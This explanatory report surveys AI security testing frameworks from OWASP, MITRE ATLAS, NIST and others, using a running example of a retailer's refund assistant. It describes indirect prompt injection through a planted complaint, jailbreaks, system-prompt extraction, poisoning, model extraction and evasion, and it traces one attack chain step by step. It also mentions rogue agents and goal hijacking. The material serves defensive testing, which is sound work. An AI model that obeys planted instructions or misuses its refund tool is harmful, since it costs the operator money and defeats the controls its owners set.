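# Security testing frameworks for AI models and applications from OWASP, Tenable and other organisations

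## What does it mean to test the security of an AI system?

Security testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out, with the owner's permission, whether an adversary could make the system do something it should not, extract private information from it or disable it. Companies have tested ordinary software this way for decades. An AI system needs most of the same tests and some new ones, because part of its behaviour comes from a model trained on data, not from instructions a programmer wrote. Many organisations have published frameworks for the new tests, including OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that runs open projects on software security; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the US research organisation MITRE; and security companies such as Tenable. These frameworks differ widely. One is a list of ten risks, and another is a program that sends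 attack prompts to a model and counts the failures.

### An assistant that can issue refunds

An online retailer might have a customer-support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the application searches company documents (the returns policy, product manuals and notes on earlier support cases). It puts the passages it finds into a prompt, along with the question and the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The application sends the prompt to a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. The continuation is usually an answer for the customer, but sometimes it is a refund request, which the application passes to a tool that sends the money.

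Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model passages from a document store to use in its answers. The refund tool also makes the assistant an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes an agent as a loop: software prompts the model, uses the output to call a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. The assistant might reach its refund tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and the tools and data they use. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes degrees of agency, from a camera that opens a door to a system that plans and acts in a loop with no human involved. The retailer's assistant is closer to the camera, though it can lose money by paying refunds that nobody has approved.

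A tester can examine four parts of this system: the model, the application, the infrastructure and the data. OWASP's guide to AI testing has a chapter on each. Testing the model means sending prompts to the language model by itself and checking its responses. Testing the application means using the assistant as the retailer built it, with its system prompt, document search and refund tool, to see, for example, whether a customer can get a refund on someone else's order. The infrastructure consists of the underlying servers, accounts, access keys and databases, which an intruder might reach without using the assistant. The data are the company documents and the text the model learned from, and the tester checks who can change them and what private information they contain.

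Test results for one part of an AI system do not carry over to another. As OWASP puts it, "The model is not the system." Most retailers would rent the model from a supplier, who runs it and the machines it sits on, while the retailer stays responsible for the prompts, the retrieved documents, the tool's permissions and what happens to the output. Even if the supplier's model tests well, the refund tool may not check order numbers. Conversely, a model that does badly in a laboratory may do little harm inside an application that gives it nothing to act on.

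### The attacks

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is a customer who types an instruction that competes with the retailer's system prompt. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content the model reads, such as a web page or document. For example, someone who knows that the retailer keeps complaints in its document store can put an instruction in a complaint, without ever using the chat. The instruction may take effect weeks later, when a different customer's question causes the system to retrieve that passage. That customer sees only their own question, not the rest of the prompt.

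A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A retailer's assistant might explain how to disable the safety guard on a power tool that the retailer sells. Attackers can use prompt injection to deliver a jailbreak, but many injections work without one. If an attacker plants an instruction to refund an order, there is no trained refusal to overcome, because the assistant routinely issues refunds to honest customers.

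Evasion attacks are older than chatbots and usually target classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Suppose the retailer runs a separate model that marks each refund request as honest or fraudulent. A fraudster carries out an evasion attack by making small changes to a request, perhaps to the amount or the hour, until the classifier marks it as honest. The request is still fraudulent, and a human reader would hardly notice the changes.

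Data poisoning is tampering with training, fine-tuning or retrieved data to change what a model does. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) If the retailer fine-tunes its model on past support conversations, people who can write those conversations can influence the result. The document store is an easier target. A forged policy page that promises refunds for ten years is poisoned data, even though it contains no instruction. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning by control of the training data, and discuss tampering with a document store under indirect prompt injection, whereas OWASP lists poisoning of the document store as a separate threat. Two test reports may therefore put the same forged page under different headings.

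Model extraction is copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A rival could send the fraud classifier thousands of requests, record the verdicts and train a substitute on them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an exact copy is impossible, so attackers settle for a model that performs about as well. That is often enough, because attackers tend to use the copy to prepare other attacks. With a substitute for the fraud classifier, for example, they can rehearse evasion attacks without the retailer seeing the failed attempts.

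Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was among them. One of the most widely used versions of the attack classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is below the average error on training examples. If the retailer had fine-tuned on real support cases, an outsider might use this attack to check whether a particular person had complained about a medical product.

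### Why a penetration test is not enough

The established way to look for weaknesses in a working system is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into it within an agreed scope. Under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, evaluators mimic real attacks, often with attackers' tools, and mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. These methods are useful for testing the retailer's assistant, but some of penetration testers' usual assumptions do not hold for it.

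Conventional software tests rely on the same input giving the same output. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), an article by a penetration-testing manager at a security company, contrasts a function that must return a discount of 10 for a price of 100 with a model that must summarise meeting notes. One line of code can check the discount, but the summary has no single right answer to check against. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, so two good summaries of the same notes may have hardly a sentence in common.

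The tester can set a rule in advance that no money is paid out without a matching order, whatever the assistant writes. The tester then repeats the same attack many times and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal under stated conditions. If 4 attempts in 200 produce an unearned refund, the rate is 2 per cent for that attack, model version and system prompt. Fixing the random seed, or setting the model to always choose its most likely continuation, makes runs easier to repeat but doesn't stop the model from breaking the rule.

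NVISO describes a chatbot whose single rule was never to reveal its system prompt. Its developers had tested it against known jailbreak patterns, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with an untested variation on a familiar trick. The story is anonymous and proves little by itself, but the problem is general, because nobody can list every way to word a request.

Instructions and data also reach a language model through the same channel. In the assistant's prompt, the retailer's instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's question form a single run of text, and nothing in the model enforces a border between them. Vassilev and colleagues liken this to SQL injection, the decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. David C calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December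 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can rule out SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text apart from the command so that the database can never run it as one. A language model offers no such separation. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far.

Both sources agree about the cause, but their difference over the analogy matters to testers because a finding of SQL injection ends with a repair and a retest, while a finding of prompt injection may have no complete repair. David C prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with its own privileges that an outsider can misuse. If that is right, testers should assume that some injection will get through and spend more time on what it could cause. Where a model has tools, he puts the impact at the worst an attacker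 could do with direct access to them, which for the retailer means every refund the tool can pay.

Flaws found by testing are usually harder to fix in a language model than in conventional software. A conventional flaw is usually in a particular line or function of the source code, where a programmer can correct it. A language model's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical weights, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit these for vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source software. Blocking the phrases that worked in the test helps little, because an attacker can always find another wording. Rewriting the system prompt or retraining the model may lower the attack success rate, but a firm limit has to come from ordinary code around the model, such as a refund tool that requires an employee's approval for refunds above £50.

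Any change to the model, prompt, retrieval sources or tools puts earlier test results in doubt, because even a small one can alter how the system behaves under attack. OWASP therefore advises teams to version these components together and retest after a change.

Much of the assistant is still ordinary software that ordinary testing covers. NVISO lists authentication, input validation, output filtering and rate limiting, which caps how many requests a user can send. Testers can check, with repeatable results, whether a customer can log in as somebody else or call the refund tool directly without going through the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform beneath an AI system to conventional cybersecurity, and OWASP likewise presents AI security as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme. Some familiar security problems also occur in new parts of the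 system. When a company copies its documents into a search index for RAG, the index rarely enforces each document's original access rights, so the assistant may quote from a file that the customer had no right to open. Testers can find this flaw by using two accounts with different permissions, without needing a clever prompt.

Organisations that want a wider search use red teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or programs act as the adversary, usually with a broader and more open-ended goal than a penetration test. For example, a penetration tester might have a week to break into the refund system, while a red team might be asked to use the assistant to get money out of the retailer by any route it can find. The term has become broader still in AI, where Vassilev and colleagues define it to include the search for unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, which can reveal failures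 that involve no attacker.

### Where security testing stops

Security testing assumes an adversary. Suppose a retailer's AI assistant pays a refund that it should have declined. This is a quality failure if the model misread the returns policy, a fairness failure if it is more generous to customers with certain surnames, and a security failure if a planted instruction triggered the payment. The retailer may lose the same sum each time, but different tests would have caught the fault. A quality or fairness test typically measures how the assistant performs across a sample of the customers it is likely to meet, while a security tester looks for the input that an attacker would choose. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy accordingly excludes failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy. OWASP's *General controls* similarly distinguishes risks to AI, such as attacks, from risks by AI,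 such as threats to fairness and safety.

Jailbreaks concern both safety and security testers. If a jailbroken system gives a dangerous answer about a power tool, the answer matters to safety testers because it could hurt people, and to security testers because somebody has deliberately defeated a restriction. Vassilev and colleagues covered such cases by adding misuse to the traditional list of attackers' goals, which are to disrupt a system, corrupt its output and extract private information.

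Tests of what a model can do as an attacker are different again, although they share much of the vocabulary. The tester gives the model a target, such as a piece of software with a hidden flaw, and sees whether it can break in. The result helps in judging how dangerous the model could be if someone misused it, but is of very little use for the retailer's problem. A model may follow an instruction in a complaint email whether or not it is good at hacking.

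### Six kinds of framework

Published frameworks help with different parts of this work, and much confusion comes from asking one kind for what only another provides.

A risk list names the problems its compilers consider most serious. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (large language model applications), which ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 edition. OWASP recommends the list for quick awareness and says it is deliberately incomplete, so working through all ten entries does not amount to testing the security of a retailer's assistant.

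An attack catalogue describes how attackers operate. MITRE ATLAS sorts known methods into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). NVISO explains that testers can map their tests onto ATLAS to see which tactics and techniques they have not covered.

Neither kind explains how to test for a particular problem. A test guide does this through test cases, each of which describes a procedure with an objective, inputs and a result to look for. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which the foundation still classes as an incubator project, is an example.

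A verification standard is used to judge whether a system has enough protection in place, and it describes the state of the system rather than test procedures. It consists of verification requirements, which are statements about a system that an assessor can confirm or refute. For example, a requirement for the retailer might be that the refund tool rejects any order that does not belong to the logged-in customer. OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) has three levels of verification, so that an organisation can choose how strict an assessment it needs.

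Test tools and benchmarks are software and data that a tester can run to measure how often an attack works on a system. The open-source program garak searches models for such weaknesses. A benchmark adds a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so testers can compare one system with another. In the AgentDojo benchmark, which Vassilev and colleagues also mention, the attack arrives in the data that an agent's tools return, much as a planted complaint would reach the retailer's assistant.

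An exposure-management scheme covers the whole organisation. It continuously finds assets and weaknesses and ranks them by the attack paths they open, so the organisation knows what it has and what to fix first. Security teams are likely to encounter Tenable's version. Such a scheme might discover that the marketing department has set up an assistant with a forgotten key to the refund system, but it would not show whether a planted complaint could make the assistant issue a refund.

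## Which attacks do the frameworks tell testers to look for?

Testers usually take a published list of risks or attacks and work out how each one could happen in the system they are testing. The best-known sources are two lists from OWASP, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. They overlap a good deal. For example, all four cover an instruction hidden in a complaint to make the retailer's assistant pay a refund. But OWASP ranks risks by importance, MITRE arranges attacks by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage, and NIST sorts them by what the attacker wants, knows and can reach.

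### OWASP's ten risks for applications

OWASP (2026) presents its Top 10 for LLM Applications as a guide to the most critical risks, with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations. The third edition, published in August 2026, kept the ten categories of the 2025 edition but renamed one and reranked eight. The old and new ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the changes by the security vendor Invicti. The examples apply each risk to the retailer's assistant.

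| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What could happen to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A planted complaint makes it issue a refund |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | It gives one customer another's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Its refund tool can pay any sum on any order |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The retailer installs a model that someone has tampered with |
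| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Forged conversations enter the fine-tuning data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A few requests run up a huge computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | It invents a returns rule and pays out under it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the description of the refund tool |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Document search returns a passage the customer may not see |
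| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The support page runs code contained in an answer |

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the reshuffle changed the meaning of eight of the ten codes. "LLM03", for example, meant supply chain in 2025 and now means excessive agency. A test report that cites one of these eight codes without a year is therefore ambiguous. The OWASP website added to the confusion. Eric (2026), a Taiwanese blogger, found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that on 12 August the project's landing page still showed the 2025 list and described it as the latest, although the new edition was already on another page of the site.

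Prompt injection stayed first, and OWASP widened the entry. It now covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and instructions planted in a system's lasting memory, where they can affect every later session. The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes a new example similar to the retailer's planted complaint. An attacker plants text in a channel that needs few privileges but that the system trusts, such as a support ticket. The model then acts on the text with its own higher privileges, doing things the attacker could not do directly.

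Excessive agency means that a model has more power to act than its job requires. OWASP gives three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The retailer's refund tool would have too much functionality if it could also change a customer's bank details, too many permissions if it could refund other people's orders, and too much autonomy if it could pay large sums without an employee's approval. A tester can check all three by reading the tool's configuration and calling the tool directly.

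The entry rose three places because both the votes and the incident record indicated that damage occurs in agents. One critic of the move, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that restricting an AI system's agency also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be a fair worry about systems that maintain software, but it has little relevance to a support assistant, which doesn't repair anything and needs only permission to refund the order in question.

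Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, from tenth to sixth. The older version of the problem was a flood of requests that made a service unavailable. OWASP now stresses that an attacker can spend almost nothing on a request that is very expensive to answer. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including repeated calls to the model and retries of failed steps. A tester who only checks that the retailer limits requests per minute will miss this problem, so testers should also measure what the most expensive single request costs. The entry also covers model extraction, or model theft, because copying a model takes a great many queries.

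System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure. Hidden context is everything the application gives the model but doesn't show the user, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it, and so to keep passwords and access keys out of it. Under the 2026 entry, a leaked system prompt such as the one in NVISO's story might rate as informational or critical, depending on what it contained and what an attacker could do with it.

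Improper output handling fell from fifth to last, but its low rank is no reason to stop testing for it. The entry concerns applications that pass a model's output to other software without checking it. OWASP extended its scope to include programs that automatically fetch any link in the output, which can send private data to an attacker's server. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell only because the risks above it became more urgent. Testers already have good methods for finding this flaw, since web security teams have dealt with unchecked input for decades.

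Misinformation is unusual on a list of security risks because it needs no attacker. NIST's taxonomy excludes inaccuracy without an adversary, but OWASP includes it because software now acts on what models write. If the retailer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that the returns period is a year, the customer is annoyed, but the retailer also loses money if the mistake triggers the refund tool. Red teaming may not show how often this happens, because measuring that takes a large sample of ordinary questions.

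A ranking does not show how the ten risks combine, so OWASP also drew them as three rings. *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a post on the Swiss security blog DCOD, describes the outer ring as the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds risks that make an attack worse once it has begun: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. At the centre are the final harms, which are disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation. Attacks move inwards, but OWASP advises defenders to start with the harm they most need to avoid and plan outwards. For the retailer that harm is an unearned refund. It does not quite match any of the three central harms and is closest to excessive agency, in the middle ring, so the retailer's testers would do better to decide for themselves what belongs at the centre.

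Eric sorted the entries differently, by their recommended mitigations. For six of the ten, the main defences apply during a single request, from the customer's question to the action that follows. Supply chain and poisoning attacks compromise the system when a model, component or dataset is added or changed, perhaps months before the question. Testers who have only the chat window can learn a lot about the six but very little about supply chain and poisoning, which they could assess only by seeing where the retailer got its model and who can edit its documents.

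### How votes and incidents make a ranking

Until 2026, OWASP based its ranking on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for 75 per cent of the ranking and the incidents for 25 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to override practitioners' judgement.

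A hypothetical example shows how a quarter of the weight can affect the ranking. Suppose the ranking is a weighted average of two ranks, and three risks compete for seventh, eighth and ninth place.

| Invented risk | Rank by votes | Rank by incidents | 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 7.25 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 7.75 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 7.00 |

The lowest figure ranks highest, so C overtakes the other two and finishes seventh. If C had come fifth in the incident record, its figure would have been 8.00 and it would have stayed ninth. Only a wide gap between votes and incidents moves an entry under this weighting. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident record.

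However, OWASP cannot have used exactly this calculation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incidents. If it ranked first in the vote and, say, twelfth on incidents, its weighted average rank would be 3.75. Votes and incidents agreed on sensitive information disclosure, so second place in both would give it an average of 2.00 and the top spot. A weighted average of scores, rather than ranks, could give the published result. If prompt injection scored 100 from voters and 4 from incidents, and disclosure scored 70 and 80, the totals would be 76 and 72.5. Prompt injection would stay first because it won the vote by a wide margin. Alternatively, the project leads may have kept it first by judgement, though they told ReversingLabs that the weighting determined every final rank.

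Practitioners' judgement and the incident record both have weaknesses. Many of the practitioners who shape these lists work for companies that sell security products, and so does Wilson, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*. They may well know the risks best, but they also have reasons to focus on the ones their products address. The incident record depends on what people chose to report and how software then classified it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides some reassurance about the classification. In a pilot sample, after researchers had refined the prompts, a language model's labels for incident reports agreed with human labels at least as well as people agreed with each other. However, the pilot used five other classification schemes, and accurate classification does not make up for incidents that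 were never reported.

### Why so few prompt-injection incidents?

OWASP attributes the gap between the vote and the record to a "defense effect". It says security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

The incident data can't establish that. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the share of successes that end up in a database under the right heading. A record of 50 incidents could therefore reflect strong defences, rare attacks or poor reporting. With strong defences, attackers might make 100,000 attempts, with one in a thousand succeeding and half of those successes recorded. If attacks are rare, there might be 200 attempts, with half succeeding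 and half of those successes recorded. With poor reporting, there might be 10,000 attempts and 5,000 successes, with only one success in a hundred recorded.

Some attacks may well go unreported or be recorded under another label. Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use, but the retailer built its assistant for its own use. If a planted complaint drew out a few refunds, the retailer might not notice, or it might treat the loss as fraud and tell nobody. Most reports describe effects, and prompt injection is a cause, so a leak that began with an injected instruction may be recorded as sensitive information disclosure. RockCyber, the consultancy of Rock Lambros, who led the 2026 edition with Wilson, allows for this in its blog posts. It suggests that where votes and incidents disagree, "either the category is badly drawn or the evidence has not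 caught up."

The idea that defences explain the low count also seems to conflict with Wilson's own remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The two claims can both be true if the effective defences lie outside the model. For example, an assistant that can pay only the logged-in customer's own refunds may follow a planted instruction without losing any money, and nobody would record an incident. The permissions would have prevented the loss, but the injection would still have succeeded.

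Other evidence could settle the matter. Companies could count the attempts that their filters block, or run the same attacks with the defences switched on and off. If the defence effect is real, companies with weak defences should suffer noticeably more successful injections than similar companies with strong ones. A confidential survey of security teams would give some idea of how much goes unreported. Until someone collects such figures, prompt injection's first place is based on the vote. Testers lose little by accepting that ranking, because the attack takes little effort to try and a team can measure how its own assistant responds without knowing how often others fail.

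### A separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, also labelled 2026. It numbers its entries ASI01 to ASI10:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
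- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents, meaning agents that depart from their intended purpose

Some of these overlap with the older list. Agent goal hijack, for example, is often the result of a successful prompt injection, as when the planted complaint replaces "answer this customer" with "refund this order". Others have no real counterpart in the older list. If the retailer used one agent to read complaints and another to approve refunds, a tester would need to check whether the approving agent can tell a genuine request from a forged one, and what happens when the reading agent makes a mistake. In a cascading failure, one false entry in a customer's record could lead several other agents to act on it before any employee noticed.

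*Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that an agent often does the most damage with actions it is allowed to take. Testers can easily check that the assistant never calls a forbidden tool, but it is harder to check that it calls a permitted tool for the right reason. A refund looks the same in the tool's log whether or not the customer was entitled to it, so the tester has to know which refunds were justified.

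OWASP separates the two lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application. The project leads assign a risk to the agentic list once the model becomes an actor, with tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The division is not always clear. Excessive agency is about tools and permissions, yet it is on the LLM list, with a cross-reference to the agentic list. The retailer's assistant has a refund tool and can cause real losses, but it is still a component of a support website and may remember nothing from one conversation to the next. Invicti advises organisations to use both lists for anything close to an agent, and reports that OWASP regards neither as complete alone. Using both causes some duplication, since the planted complaint will come up at least twice.

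### MITRE ATLAS and the course of an attack

MITRE's catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE and Microsoft released with partners including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks, so that security teams could think about attacks on machine learning in a familiar form. MITRE later renamed it ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems).

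ATLAS is a grid in which each column lists the techniques for one tactic. Some techniques have sub-techniques, such as direct and indirect prompt injection. In late 2025 the grid had about 15 tactics and more than 60 techniques. MITRE has released new versions since then and updates ATLAS often, so a team that maps its tests to the grid should record which version it used.

The planted complaint shows how the tactics fit together. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, reading the retailer's help pages and learning that an assistant handles complaints. For resource development, they open a customer account and place a cheap order. They chat with the assistant to find out what it can do, which ATLAS calls discovery. They might then test different wordings on a similar model of their own, as part of attack staging. Filing the complaint gives them initial access, because it puts their text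 in the retailer's document store, and persistence, because the text stays there until someone deletes it.

The attack goes no further until the assistant retrieves the complaint and the model acts on it, which is execution. The attacker also gains privileges, because the refund tool has powers that no customer has. If the complaint reads like any other, it may get past a filter or an employee, which falls under defence evasion. The final tactic is impact, which here is the loss of money. Real attacks may skip tactics or return to earlier ones. This attacker, for example, did not need to steal data.

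With the attack laid out this way, testers can check whether new complaints go into the document store without review, whether the assistant describes its tools to anyone who asks, and whether the refund tool checks who owns an order. A team that thought only of "prompt injection" might have tested only how the model reacts to the text. If all of a team's tests fall under execution, the team hasn't examined how an attacker would get in or how long they could stay.

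ATLAS supports its techniques with case studies of real attacks and of demonstrations by researchers. One covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users flooded with abusive messages in 2016. Tay began to post abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In another, researchers noticed that an email filter from the security company Proofpoint included its scores in message headers. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter and used the copy to work out which messages the real one would let through. A fraudster could try the same sequence of model extraction and evasion on the retailer's fraud classifier. A case study shows that a technique has worked at least once, but not how often attackers use it, and MITRE doesn't rank its entries by frequency or harm.

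An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE's ATLAS and ATT&CK, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. A tester can therefore start with an OWASP risk and find the MITRE techniques that lead to it. The mapping is necessarily rough because it links attackers' actions to risks such as excessive agency, which is a property of the retailer's design.

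### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's AI 100-2 is more academic in purpose. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues aim to give researchers and practitioners a common vocabulary, and they classify each attack along several dimensions instead of ranking it or placing it in a sequence.

Attacks are classified first by the type of system they target. Predictive AI includes classifiers such as a retailer's fraud model, and the main attacks on it are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks such as membership inference. Generative AI includes language models, and the main attacks on it are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. Attacks are then classified by the stage of the system's life cycle. An attacker may tamper with the data or the model during training, or attack the system once it is in use.

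An attacker may want to disrupt the system, corrupt its output, obtain private information or, for generative models, misuse the model. Attackers also differ in what they can control or query, such as the training data, the model, the inputs or the documents that the system retrieves. Their knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model including its weights, to black-box, where they can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two.

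An evasion attack on the retailer's fraud classifier is an attack on predictive AI during use that aims to corrupt its output. A fraudster who sends in requests and sees only the verdicts has black-box knowledge. The planted complaint is an attack on generative AI during use and has a similar goal, but the attacker's access is quite different, because they control a document and never need to query the model. A tester who only typed messages into the chat would not have tested this kind of access.

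This makes the taxonomy especially useful for describing the conditions of a test. An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker had access to. A white-box tester, who has the fraud classifier's weights, can calculate which small change to a request will most alter the verdict, whereas a black-box tester has to find it by trial and error. The first might succeed in 60 per cent of attempts and the second in 5 per cent against the same classifier. The retailer would want the white-box figure to learn how fragile the classifier is, and the black-box figure to judge what an ordinary fraudster could do today.

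The taxonomy is less convenient for day-to-day test planning. It has no ranking to help a small team decide where to start. According to Invicti, the nine frameworks in OWASP's appendix include two other NIST documents but not AI 100-2. A team that wants to use the taxonomy with the OWASP list has to match the categories itself. Poisoning will be hard to match because the two classify a forged policy page differently.

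### From a named risk to a test

A team could read all four documents and agree that prompt injection is the retailer's biggest problem, but still not know how to test for it. OWASP's attack scenarios describe how an attack might happen, and MITRE's case studies describe attacks that have taken place. Neither specifies how many wordings to try, how many times to repeat each one, whether to plant the text in a complaint or type it in the chat, or what to record. OWASP put such procedures in its separate AI Testing Guide.

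The gap makes claims of coverage hard to interpret, because two testers can truthfully say they tested for LLM01, the first risk on the OWASP list, after running very different tests. One might type five known injection phrases into the chat, see five refusals and report that the assistant passed. Another might plant instructions in complaints, product reviews and order notes, run each of them 200 times against the live configuration and report the same result.

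The lists also don't set a rate of successful attacks at which the assistant should stay offline. If 4 attempts in 200 produce an unearned refund, the retailer can learn from OWASP's list that the risk ranks first, from MITRE's which techniques the attacker used and from NIST's what kind of access the attack required, but not whether that rate is too high.

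## How does the OWASP AI Testing Guide work?

The OWASP AI Testing Guide is a free collection of 32 test procedures, with introductory chapters on how to choose among them. Marco Morana and Matteo Meucci wrote the first draft between April and June 2025. OWASP (2025) then invited comments from volunteers and companies, and released version 1 on 26 November. Meucci had led the OWASP Testing Guide for web applications from 2006 to 2020, according to *AI Inside*, his slides for a conference talk (Meucci, 2025). The AI guide has the same basic form, with a numbered test for each kind of weakness.

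In March 2026, the project's road map and page listed no release after version 1. However, each test is a separate text file in a public repository where anyone can propose changes, so the wording may change between releases. A test report should therefore give the date of the copy the testers used.

The guide's Creative Commons licence lets people adapt it if they credit OWASP and share the result on the same terms, and several condensed versions exist. Some give the wrong number of tests. For example, *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions by the GitHub user mastepanoski that lets AI agents run the tests, gives the total as 44. But its own numbering includes 14 application tests, 7 model tests, 6 infrastructure tests and 5 data tests, a total of 32, which matches the number of test files in OWASP's repository.

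### From a map of the system to a set of tests

The guide begins with threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong in a system before testing it. The first step is to map the system's architecture. According to Kumar's *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*, an explainer from a training company, the guide does this with Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and divides the system into application, model, infrastructure and data. Google's framework breaks these down into components and describes the risks to each. For example, an attacker who tampered with the code needed to train and run a model could drastically change the model's behaviour.

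The retailer's map would show the chat window, the document store and its search index, the rented language model, the fraud classifier, the refund tool and the order database. It should also show what passes between them and who can write to each component. For example, a line from the public complaints form to the document store would show that any customer can submit text that reaches the model.

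In the second step, the team derives threats from the map. The guide has one section on matching OWASP's known threats to parts of the architecture and another on threats to responsible AI, such as bias. The team then looks for a test that covers each threat, as the table shows for some parts of the retailer's system. The guide's full codes begin with "AITG".

| Part of the system | Threat | Test |
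|---|---|---|
| Chat window | A customer types instructions that compete with the system prompt | APP-01, prompt injection |
| Document store | A complaint contains an instruction to the model | APP-02, indirect prompt injection |
| Search index | A forged policy page comes up instead of the real one | APP-08, embedding manipulation |
| Refund tool | The model requests a refund on somebody else's order | APP-06, agentic behaviour limits |
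| Support page | A customer's browser runs code contained in an answer | APP-05, unsafe outputs |
| Fraud classifier | A fraudster disguises a request as honest | MOD-01, evasion attacks |
| Fine-tuned model | An outsider learns who has complained | MOD-04, membership inference |
| Software libraries and model files | Someone alters a file before the retailer installs it | INF-01, supply-chain tampering |

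Few systems need all 32 tests. A retailer that has never fine-tuned a model can skip the test for fine-tuning poisoning, provided it records the reason so that someone can revisit the decision if the system changes. Teams in a hurry may be tempted to skip the map. mastepanoski's version requires a description of the system but only recommends including the architecture. An AI agent working from the description alone might miss that complaints enter the document store.

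The remaining steps are the same for every test. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, a summary on a security blog, lists them as defining the objective, executing the test, interpreting the response and recommending a remedy. The sequence ends with the recommendation, so the retailer has to schedule a retest itself. The retest should repeat the original test under the same conditions and then try new wordings, because a filter may now block only the old ones.

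Contributors write the tests to a common template. Its main parts are the objective, the inputs to try (which security testers call payloads), the responses that indicate a weakness, and the remedies. The objective defines what the test is meant to find out, and therefore what a good result does not show. The payloads are examples that a tester should adapt, because an instruction planted for an email assistant may have no effect on one that handles refunds. Describing the responses that indicate a weakness in advance makes it harder for a team to explain away an awkward result. The guide also suggests tools, but testers can use others.

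### The four groups

| Group | Tests, in the guide's order |
|---|---|
| Application (APP, 14) | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; sensitive data leak; input leakage; unsafe outputs; agentic behaviour limits; prompt disclosure; embedding manipulation; model extraction; content bias; hallucinations; toxic output; over-reliance on AI; explainability and interpretability |
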